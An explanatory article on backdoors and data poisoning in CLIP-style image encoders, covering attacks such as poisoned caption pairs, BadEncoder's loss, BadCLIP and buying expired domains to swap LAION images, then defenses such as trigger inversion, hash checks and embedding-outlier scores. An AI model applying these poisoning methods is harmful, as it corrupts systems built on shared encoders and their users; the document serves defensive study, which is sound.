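# Defenses against backdoors and data poisoning in pre-trained vision and vision-language models

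## How poisoned data and backdoors get into pre-trained vision models

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding. Training pushes the encoder to give similar pictures similar embeddings, which makes a good encoder useful for many tasks beyond its original one. For example, to sort traffic signs, someone can run photographs through a trained encoder and train a small classifier on the embeddings, using far fewer labelled images than they would otherwise need. Training an encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so most people download one that a company or research group has already trained. The best known of these pre-trained models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which joins an image encoder to a text encoder.

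Using pre-trained vision models requires trust at two points. Their makers collect training images from the web without looking at them, and users download weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) that no human can read. An attacker who can tamper with either the images or the weights can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. For example, a small square in the corner of a photograph might make the model classify any picture as a banana. The model works as usual on pictures without the square, so an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the backdoor.

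### How the encoders learn

Some encoders learn from images without labels or captions. SimCLR, a popular method for training them, makes two altered copies of each image in a batch, using random changes such as cropping and blurring. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) explains that SimCLR then adjusts the encoder so that two copies of the same image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Methods that learn by making the vectors of matching items more similar and those of other items less similar are called contrastive learning.

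CLIP applies the same idea to images and their captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching the web for 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI never released that dataset (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024). Other groups have trained open versions of CLIP on public collections such as LAION, which imitates the original dataset and was filtered with the original CLIP model.

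During training CLIP sees a batch of $N$ pairs at a time and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. Write $z^x_j$ for the embedding of image $j$, $z^t_k$ for the embedding of caption $k$, and sim for cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a number, itself adjusted in training, that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. In the notation of Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, the loss that training tries to make small is

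$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_k,z^t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau)}
$$

The left half goes through the images and compares each with every caption; the right half goes through the captions and compares each with every image. Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$:

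| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bicycle by a wall" | "a red truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| photo of the truck | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For the dog photo, dividing by 0.1 gives 5, 2 and 1, and exponentiating gives 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The right caption accounts for 148.4 of the 158.5 total, a share of 0.94, whose negative logarithm is 0.07. Every row and column contains the same three numbers, so the loss for the whole batch is also 0.07, which leaves the model little to learn from these pairs.

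Now suppose an attacker has pasted a small square onto the truck photo and changed its caption to "a photo of a banana". The photo's similarities to the three captions might then be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its own caption gets a share of only 0.21, and the photo's term in the loss rises to 1.55. Training lowers the loss by moving the photo's embedding toward the banana caption. With one such pair, the model might just memorize that photo. If the attacker plants a few hundred pairs, each with a different photo but the same square, the square is the only thing the photos have in common, and the easiest way to fit them all is to learn to associate the square with the banana caption.

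Real batches are much bigger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs, so every image competed against 32,767 wrong captions.

### One encoder, many systems

A planted behavior in an encoder is worse than one in an ordinary classifier because people build many systems on the same weights.

CLIP can classify images with no further training. The user writes one sentence for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a truck"), embeds the sentences with the text encoder, and gives each image the label whose sentence has the closest embedding to the image's. Using this method, called zero-shot classification, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, on the ImageNet benchmark of 1,000 object classes without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. A user who has labelled images can instead keep the encoder fixed and train a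 simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. An image search engine can also use CLIP by embedding the typed query and returning the images with the nearest embeddings. Large vision-language models (LVLMs) such as LLaVA feed the output of an image encoder into a language model, which answers questions about the image in text.

All of these systems receive the image only as the encoder's output. If a trigger moves a truck's embedding to the region where banana images usually fall, a zero-shot classifier will label the truck "banana", a linear probe trained on clean data probably will too, and a search for bananas will return the truck. This can happen even if whoever built the probe or the search engine did nothing wrong. Downstream models don't always inherit the backdoor, though. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found backdoored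 CLIP models in which the trigger worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear probe using the same encoder, and they did not settle why. Attacks on LVLMs have further complications because a language model produces the answer from the encoder's output.

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* that poisoned data can manipulate image search results. They paired captions about sheep with one photo of an aeroplane, then fine-tuned CLIP (continued its training on a smaller dataset). The poisoned pairs made up 0.08% of the data. Afterwards, the photo appeared in the top five results for 93% of unseen sheep captions, compared with 3% of randomly chosen captions.

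### Two kinds of attack and three measurements

Like the sheep-to-aeroplane attack, targeted poisoning of a classifier uses no trigger. The attacker picks one picture in advance and plants training samples so that the model misclassifies that picture but otherwise behaves as usual. A backdoor has to work on any picture to which someone adds the trigger, including pictures the attacker has never seen. In both attacks, the target is the class, caption or image that the attacker wants the model to match to the input, and the poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker planted.

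Some defenses look for signs of a backdoor trigger, either a patch that recurs across many images or a pattern that sends every input to the same label. These defenses can miss targeted poisoning, which produces neither sign and instead pairs one image (or near copies of it) with many captions that do not fit.

Papers on backdoors report two numbers for the model. Clean accuracy (CA) is the percentage of ordinary test images it labels correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test images with the trigger that it assigns to the target. The attacker wants a high ASR without disturbing CA, while a defender wants an ASR near zero with little loss of CA. An ASR is hard to interpret without the rate at which a clean model would pick the target anyway, which can be substantial. On a dataset of house-number digits, Jia and colleagues found that a clean classifier already assigned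 37.5% of triggered images to the target, because the target digit was the most common one.

Detectors give each sample a suspicion score, so they need a different measure, the AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two poisoned samples score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When poison is rare, even a detector with a high AUC can discard far more clean samples than poisoned ones. In a dataset of three million samples with 300 poisoned ones, a detector that catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean data will remove 285 poisoned samples and about 30,000 clean ones.

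### Planting samples in the training data

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison CLIP-style training, and most later work copies their setup. For targeted poisoning, they paired one image with many captions that mention the target, such as every caption in the dataset containing the word "basketball". They used many different captions because the model can fit a mismatched pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, and the attacker wants only the image's to move. When one image has many different captions, moving its embedding is simpler than moving all of theirs. For a backdoor, they used the same kind of captions but paired each with a different image, onto which they pasted a small checkerboard patch.

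They trained on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images. With three poisoned samples, targeted poisoning worked in 40% of the models they trained. The backdoor needed more poisoned samples, with 300 (0.01% of the data) giving an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture. The similarity between two unrelated images was normally about 0.1 in these models but rose to 0.78 when both carried the patch, so the encoder was treating the patch as nearly the whole content of the image. Huang and colleagues later reached an ASR of 100% at the same poisoning rate with "banana" as the target.

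The absolute number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least in the range Carlini and Terzis tested. They lacked the resources to train on more data, so they shrank the dataset instead. With 300 poisoned samples, the attack worked about equally well at 50,000 samples and at 3 million. With 75, it stayed effective up to about a million samples and then weakened. Larger models learned the backdoor more reliably. A network with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million learned it in only some training runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

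All this assumes that the attacker can get samples into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do so. Collections like LAION-400M contain captions and web addresses, and users download the images themselves. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it can choose which images later users download from it. About 0.7% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains, and control over 0.01% of the collection would have cost no more than $60 a year. Link rot on this scale is plausible, since Huang and colleagues could recover only 2.3 million of CC3M's image-caption pairs when they tried to rebuild it for their own experiments.

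The buyer of a domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions, which are fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose entries whose captions already contained the label they wanted. For "apple", they picked 1,000 such entries with images on domains that were for sale, and in their own copy of the data they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other classes, keeping the total price of the domains below $1,000, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model's zero-shot classifier assigned the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. Each picture had replaced 0.00025% of the images in the dataset.

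The same training run included an attack on the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with a list of forbidden concepts, and the attack made it reject nine of the ten harmless pictures chosen as targets. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis could still write that they knew of no security-critical system that relied on classifiers of this type.

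The LAION result is the best evidence that poisoning works on a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, but it used targeted poisoning with no trigger, so it doesn't show that a few hundred patched images would plant a backdoor at that scale. The percentages come from ten pictures each and a single trained model. The 0.00025% is the poisoning rate for each attacked picture. Twenty pictures were attacked at once, so the altered images came to roughly 20,000, or 0.005% of the data. The attack is still practical, since $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M.

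Nobody has caught an attacker taking over a domain to replace the images a dataset links to. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one, in CC3M, and it was serving advertisements. Checking each download against a cryptographic hash of the original image would detect a replacement, but not an image that was already malicious when the dataset's collectors first found it.

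### Publishing a tampered model

An attacker can also skip the training data and alter a finished model. Jia and colleagues had two attackers in mind: a dishonest provider, and a third party who takes a clean encoder from an honest provider, tampers with it and uploads the result for others to download. Their attack, BadEncoder, needs a clean encoder $f$, a pile of unlabelled images $x$, a trigger $e$, and at least one reference image $r$ of the target, which the attacker can find online. It fine-tunes a copy $f'$ of the encoder to minimize a weighted sum of three terms, each an average over the images:

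$$
L_0=-\,\mathrm{sim}(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)),\qquad L_1=-\,\mathrm{sim}(f'(r),f(r)),\qquad L_2=-\,\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),f(x))
$$

Here $x\oplus e$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. Minimizing $L_0$ moves the embeddings of triggered images toward the reference image's embedding. $L_1$ keeps the reference image's embedding close to its value under the clean encoder, so that later classifiers still recognize the image as, for example, a truck. $L_2$ does the same for all ordinary images, which preserves accuracy. When Jia and colleagues dropped $L_1$, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 59%, and when they dropped either $L_0$ or $L_2$, it fell below 10%.

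They tested the attack on OpenAI's released CLIP model, using CIFAR-10 images in place of CLIP's unpublished training data. Across three datasets, the ASR was above 99% both for zero-shot classification and for classifiers trained on the embeddings, and clean accuracy never dropped by more than 1.8 percentage points. One of those six results is weaker evidence, because zero-shot CLIP classified house numbers with only 11.7% accuracy and the clean model already assigned over half the triggered images to the target. The attack also depends on the later classifier classifying the reference image correctly. In tests on a smaller encoder with three truck photos from the internet, one photo gave an ASR of 99.7%, while the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2%. But the attacker can use all three together, which gave 99.2%.

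The available defenses depend on what the defender has access to. A group that trains its own CLIP model on web data has the dataset and controls the training, so it can filter out suspicious samples beforehand or change the training procedure to prevent the poisoned samples from taking effect. Huang and colleagues assume this kind of defender, who doesn't know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate, or whether an attack occurred.

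Someone who downloads a model has only its weights, so they can't filter the training data. In the case of BadEncoder, filtering would have been pointless anyway, since the original training data may have been clean. They can only search the model for a hidden trigger, fine-tune it on trusted images to try to remove any backdoor, or inspect each input when the model is in use. The same is true if an honest publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web data. A group that trains its own model is in a much stronger position because it can use all of these defenses and also control the data.

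### The attacks a defense has to face

Most tests of defenses on CLIP use a handful of triggers that researchers first designed against ordinary classifiers. A common way to write them is $x' = m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$, where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. For a patch, $m$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere. A blended trigger lays a faint second picture over the whole image (Huang and colleagues used Hello Kitty), and SIG adds a faint periodic signal. WaNet bends the image slightly without adding a pattern. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) classes the patch as visible and WaNet as invisible. A defense that looks for a small, odd region can do well against patches but miss the other three triggers, which cover the whole image.

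Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on CC3M with each of these triggers, using either the convolutional network ResNet-50 or the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as the image encoder. The target was "banana". They measured both numbers by zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: poisoning rate | CA | ASR | ViT-B/16: poisoning rate | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 99.8% |
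| Blended | 0.1% | 16.8% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 15.7% | 95.8% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 16.3% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 82.9% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 17.1% | 95.0% | 0.07% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

In the clean-label attack in the last row, the attacker pastes the patch only onto images whose captions already mention bananas, so a check for mismatched captions finds nothing. Both this attack and WaNet largely failed on ViT-B/16, so a defense that lowers WaNet's ASR on that encoder to 5% has not achieved much. The test models are also weak, with a CA of 17% on ImageNet, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

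Unlike the attackers above, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed their attack, *BadCLIP*, to survive defenses. They observed that defenses made for CLIP-type models easily counter the earlier backdoors, so they used embeddings to guide the design of a trigger that would resist both detection and fine-tuning on clean data. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) published a different attack, also called *BadCLIP*, at the same conference. Their attack works through prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a new task with little compute. From here on, BadCLIP means the attack by Liang and colleagues.

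BadCLIP has become the hard test for defenses. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) reports that a model attacked with BadCLIP still had an ASR of 90% after repair with CleanCLIP, a well-known fine-tuning defense. According to the paper, no pre-training or fine-tuning defense known at the time had brought BadCLIP's ASR below 10%. *BadCLIP++* (2026) claims near-perfect ASR with no loss of clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, in tests that covered nineteen defenses. That rate is thirty times what a plain patch needed on ResNet-50, and on a dataset the size of LAION-400M it would mean altering more than a million images. But an attacker who publishes a tampered model can poison their own training data as heavily as they like.

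## Why defenses for labelled classifiers do not carry over

Many of the best-known backdoor defenses are older than CLIP and were designed for image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures and give each new picture one label from a fixed list. The usual attack on a classifier pastes a trigger onto some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the target label. Each defense looks for a side effect of that attack, but most of these side effects show up only when there are labels to sort by, and an encoder has none.

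### Searching for a trigger one label at a time

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it takes a large change to make every picture come out as "stop", because the same change has to override many different signs. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "stop", one small square is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this into a search. For each label $y$, they look for the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that minimize

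$$
\ell\big(y,\,f(m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1
$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the altered images the label $y$. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalizes large patterns, and the search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images. This technique is called trigger inversion.

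The search produces one candidate trigger per label, and the defender checks whether any of them is unusually small. Suppose five labels have masks of size 20, 90, 100, 105 and 115. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 15, with a median of 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this median distance by a standard constant, 1.4826, and divides each label's distance by the result to get its anomaly index. The index is 5.4 for the first label and no more than about 1 for the others. Neural Cleanse treats any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 as backdoored.

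All six backdoored classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which labels were affected. On a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. The defender also needs correctly labelled images, and most labels must have no backdoor, since otherwise a small trigger wouldn't stand out.

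ABS (artificial brain stimulation) is another scanner for classifiers that uses trigger inversion and checks each label. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that neither scanner works directly on an encoder, because an encoder has no list of labels to check and so no set of candidate triggers to compare.

With CLIP, a defender could supply the list of labels by running Neural Cleanse on a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The similarities between an image and a fixed set of sentences can serve as a classifier's scores, so Feng and colleagues seem to go too far when they rule out this approach because zero-shot classification has "no classifier to scan". But the search can only find a target on the list, and the list would have to be very long. The full search on the face recognizer took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours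 in total. At that speed, testing all 500,000 search queries behind CLIP's training data would take 84 days. Wang and colleagues cut their search time by 75% by stopping early on unpromising labels, but CLIP is a much bigger network than their face recognizer.

A backdoor's target may be a single image rather than a class. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) design an attack against large vision-language models that makes the encoder's output for a triggered picture imitate its output for one particular photograph, including details such as color and background. They argue that no scanner can go through all possible images the way Neural Cleanse goes through labels.

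### Scanning classifiers built on the encoder

A defender could instead build a classifier on the encoder and scan that. Feng and colleagues tried this with a backdoored encoder they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The attack target was a picture of the digit 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They built three classifiers on the encoder, for SVHN, STL-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (43 German traffic signs), and ran both scanners on each.

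| Classifier | Has a label for the target | Accuracy | Neural Cleanse (backdoored if above 2) | ABS (backdoored if above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | yes | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | no | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | no | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

All three rows use the same backdoored encoder. The trigger moves any picture's embedding toward that of the digit 1. The SVHN classifier has a label for that part of the embedding space, so a small patch makes it label every picture "1", and the scanners search for this kind of patch. The other two classifiers have no such label, and both scanners judged them clean.

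A clean scan of the STL-10 classifier is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is clean. The scanner looked for suspicious shortcuts only to the classifier's ten classes, all animals or vehicles, and the attacker's target was not among them. A company that sorts traffic signs could scan its classifier, find nothing, and recommend the encoder to another company that reads house numbers, where the trigger works every time. To clear the encoder this way, someone would have to scan a classifier for every task that anyone might build on it, and would need training data for each task, which may be private. A positive result is more useful, because if the classifier's own training data is clean, the backdoor must have come from the encoder.

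The STL-10 classifier may itself be unsafe. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, Feng and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of different pictures with the trigger, and 0.24 without it. A classifier that receives almost the same vector for every triggered picture will probably give them all the same label, even if the attacker didn't choose that label. Neither STL-10 nor GTSRB has a label for the target, so the paper reports no ASR for them. It is therefore unclear how often this happened or why the scanners missed it.

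This result comes from one encoder, and a score of 2.18 is only just over the threshold. But in a further test on backdoored encoders with an SVHN target, where the scanners again had a classifier with the right label, Neural Cleanse missed only one encoder and ABS missed none. So the scanners can detect this kind of backdoor if the defender happens to choose a task that includes the target.

### Looking for odd samples within a class

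Other defenses look for poisoned samples by training a network on the suspect data and examining its internal features one class at a time. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to some photos of birds and labelled them "truck". The trained network classifies these photos as trucks because of the trigger, but it classifies real trucks by parts such as wheels, so the internal features of the two groups should differ.

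Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). It takes the values in the network's last hidden layer for every sample with a given label, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One way is to compute a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The same survey notes that the groups overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images. The score can also fail on natural backdoors, which are trigger-like patterns that a network learns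 from ordinary data without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the score could not distinguish sets that included images with such patterns from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), use the same idea without clustering. Write $h_j$ for the features of sample $j$ and $\bar h$ for the average over its class. The trigger is a feature that all the poisoned samples share, so, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, it creates a dominant direction in which the class varies. Singular value decomposition finds this direction, $v_1$, and each sample gets the score

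$$
s_j=\big((h_j-\bar h)\cdot v_1\big)^2 .
$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains. In the original experiments this often removed all the poison, and the misclassification rate on triggered images came within 1% of a clean network's.

The method can fail even on labelled data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. The method had to find 100 poisoned images among 800. The experimenters specified which class to search and allowed it to flag 135 images. For most of the class pairs they tried, it found no poisoned images, apparently because their features resembled those of the clean images.

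Web data has no classes to search. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, describes the procedure as a loop over the labels in the training set. CLIP's training images have captions instead of labels, and most captions are different. A defender could group the images by a word in the caption, but an attacker can choose any word, so the defender would again have an endless list to check.

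Treating the whole dataset as one class doesn't work either, because the poison is too rare. Huang and colleagues put the usual poisoning rate for attacks on supervised classifiers at 1% to 10%, and Wang and colleagues used 10% to 20% in their own attacks. A patch backdoor in CLIP can work at 0.01%. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples lies at an average distance $d$ from the rest, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the direction that separates the two groups. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a poisoning rate of 1% adds 500 triggered images to the target class, where they make up 9% of the images and contribute $0.083d^2$. In a pool of 3 million web images, 300 poisoned ones contribute $0.0001d^2$, about 800 times less. The direction of greatest variance would almost certainly reflect some ordinary difference between photographs, such as whether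 they show indoor or outdoor scenes.

### Training loss and minimal patterns

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) records each sample's loss during training and flags the samples with the lowest loss, so it doesn't need classes. This makes sense in a classifier because a fixed patch is easier to learn than the many ways a truck can look, so the network fits the poisoned samples early.

In CLIP, a sample's loss also depends on which other samples are in its batch. In the earlier example, the dog photo's term in the loss was 0.07 when its caption competed with captions about a bicycle and a truck. If the batch gains a fourth pair with the caption "a puppy by the sea", and the dog photo's similarity to that caption is 0.45, the correct caption's share falls from 0.94 to 0.60 and the photo's loss rises to 0.52, although neither the photo nor its caption has changed. Training draws new batches at random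 in every pass, so a low loss may only mean that the batch contained no similar samples. Huang and colleagues averaged each sample's loss over the first ten passes, but in their tests on CLIP, ABL still mostly did about as well as guessing or worse.

Cognitive Distillation (CD) searches each image for the smallest part that is enough to keep the network's output unchanged. A backdoored classifier needs only the trigger to produce the target label, so an unusually small part is a sign of poisoning. CD compares outputs and doesn't use labels, so it can run on an encoder without modification.

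Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images needed larger masks than clean ones on CLIP-type models, the opposite of the pattern in labelled classifiers, so they reversed CD's rule and flagged the images with the largest masks. With that change, CD worked well against most triggers on one of their two encoders and unevenly on the other. The original rule would have removed clean images first and kept the poisoned ones, and a defender who doesn't know whether the dataset contains any poison can't tell from the scores that the rule needs reversing.

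### Learning from examples of backdoored models

MNTD detects backdoored models without assuming what a backdoor looks like. Its user trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, extracts a signature from each, and trains a meta-classifier on the signatures to tell the two groups apart. Feng and colleagues object mainly to the computation this requires. They put the time to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning at 48 hours, so training all 2,048 one after another would take 98,304 hours, or about eleven years. Huang and colleagues needed roughly 100 GPU-hours for each CLIP model they trained on CC3M, a dataset less than 1% the size of OpenAI's.

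This argument is weaker for backdoors that an attacker adds by fine-tuning an already trained encoder, as BadEncoder does, since that takes much less compute than training from scratch. Feng and colleagues made 333 backdoored encoders for their own tests, 225 of them small networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10. A defender could train a meta-classifier on encoders like these, but it would have to detect backdoors in much larger models than any in its training set.

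### What defenders can still use

Trigger inversion still works if the search has a different goal. DECREE, a scanner built by Feng and colleagues, searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical, so it needs neither a label nor a guess at the target. If a defender suspects a particular caption, the original approach needs little change, because there is only one target to test. Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse in this way and recovered a working trigger from two CLIP models.

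Outlier detection also carries over if the defender compares each sample with a random batch instead of with its class. The low poisoning rate helps the defender. If an attacker has poisoned 0.01% of the data and a batch of 1,024 samples contains one poisoned sample, there is a 90% chance that the other 1,023 are all clean. The poisoned sample then has no similar samples near it and stands out from the batch, whereas at a rate of several percent it would have many poisoned neighbours.

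Fine-tuning on clean data is a common way to repair a backdoored classifier, and it usually requires labelled images. For CLIP, trusted image-caption pairs can replace them, but fine-tuning alone is not enough against a carefully made backdoor. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

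## Filtering poisoned samples out of the training data

A group that trains its own encoder can try to remove poisoned samples before training. If that works, the model never learns the backdoor and needs no repair. The hard part is finding a few hundred poisoned pairs among millions of ordinary ones.

### Checking that the images have not changed

Carlini and colleagues propose a simple defense against attackers who replace the images behind a dataset's web addresses. When the maintainers first collect an image, they compute its SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number calculated from the file, and publish the hash next to the image's address. Nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. The user's download software hashes each image it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one.

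Checking image hashes stops swapped images completely, as long as people run the check. When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the datasets they studied, both older face collections, came with image hashes. They looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found just one that checked the hashes. CC3M, its larger successor CC12M and four LAION collections have since gained SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they observed. Three web datasets released after their paper had no hashes.

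A strict hash check discards a lot of data, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their images, and any such change gives a new hash. Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023 and compared it with a copy from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, almost all of them presumably harmless. LAION-400M changed even faster. Within about five months of its release, some 175 million of its images had changed enough to alter their CLIP embeddings noticeably.

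Filtering by perceptual hash, which stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep most of these images in the training data, and the COYO-700M dataset includes such hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a real defense.

Even a strict hash can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainers collected it, and general web crawls have no trusted original to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites, but they leave the idea to future work. The rule would also discard every photo that appears on only one site. To catch samples that were already poisoned when collected, the defender has to examine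 their content.

### Comparing images with their captions

An image whose caption doesn't match it, such as a photo of an aeroplane with a caption about sheep, may be poisoned. Yang and colleagues embed each image and its caption with an existing CLIP model, then drop every pair whose cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) exceeds a threshold. A defender chooses the threshold by checking a random sample of pairs by hand.

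They tested the filter on a variant of their sheep-to-aeroplane attack that pairs sheep captions with many different aeroplane photos. The distances of clean pairs centered around 0.75 and those of poisoned pairs around 0.85, so they set the threshold at 0.80. Without the filter, the highest-ranked aeroplane photo for a sheep caption came second in the search results on average. With the filter, it came 49th, about where the original CLIP model had put it before any fine-tuning. Ordinary searches with the filter returned the right image in the top ten 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data.

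OpenAI's CLIP, which had not trained on the poisoned pairs, computed these distances. A model that has learned to match a patch with banana captions will give patched photos with banana captions a high similarity, and the filter will keep them. The defender therefore needs a CLIP model they already trust, and a downloaded one may be backdoored. The test also used Flickr captions that people wrote to describe the photos. Web captions are often only loosely related to the image, so a threshold of 0.80 would probably remove many more clean pairs from a web dataset.

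A bigger problem is that the attacker chooses the captions. Yang and colleagues say the filter works because their attack pairs images with mismatched text. A clean-label attack has no such mismatch. On ResNet-50, it worked almost as well as the ordinary patch attack, although it needed seven times as many poisoned samples.

The buyer of an expired domain could replace its banana photos with ones that have a trigger patch. A similarity filter would miss the swap, but a hash check would catch it because the files have changed. LAION filtered its data with CLIP before publication, so users would have to run the filter again on whatever they download.

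### Looking for isolated embeddings

Huang and colleagues need neither original files nor a trusted model. They train an ordinary CLIP model on the suspect dataset, backdoor and all, and use the model's own embeddings to find the poison. This works because images with the same trigger get similar embeddings, in a region away from the ordinary photos. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train CLIP in the usual way on the whole dataset.
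2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and embed the images and the captions.
3. Give each image a score for how isolated its embedding is from the others in the batch, and repeat with new batches until every image has a score.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, with their captions, and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The simplest score is the distance from an image's embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the batch. Huang and colleagues call this distance k-dist, written here as $d_k(q)$, and use $k=16$. Its weakness is that some harmless photos are also far from everything else. If a batch contains hundreds of photos of people and only a few of deep-sea fish, every fish photo gets a large k-dist.

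The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-dist with those of its neighbors:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of $q$. If $k=2$ and an image with a k-dist of 0.9 has neighbors with k-dists of 0.3 and 0.45, the ratios are 3 and 2, so its SLOF is their average, 2.5. A fish photo might also have a k-dist of 0.9, but if its neighbors are other fish photos with k-dists of 0.8 and 0.9, its SLOF is only 1.06. A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbors.

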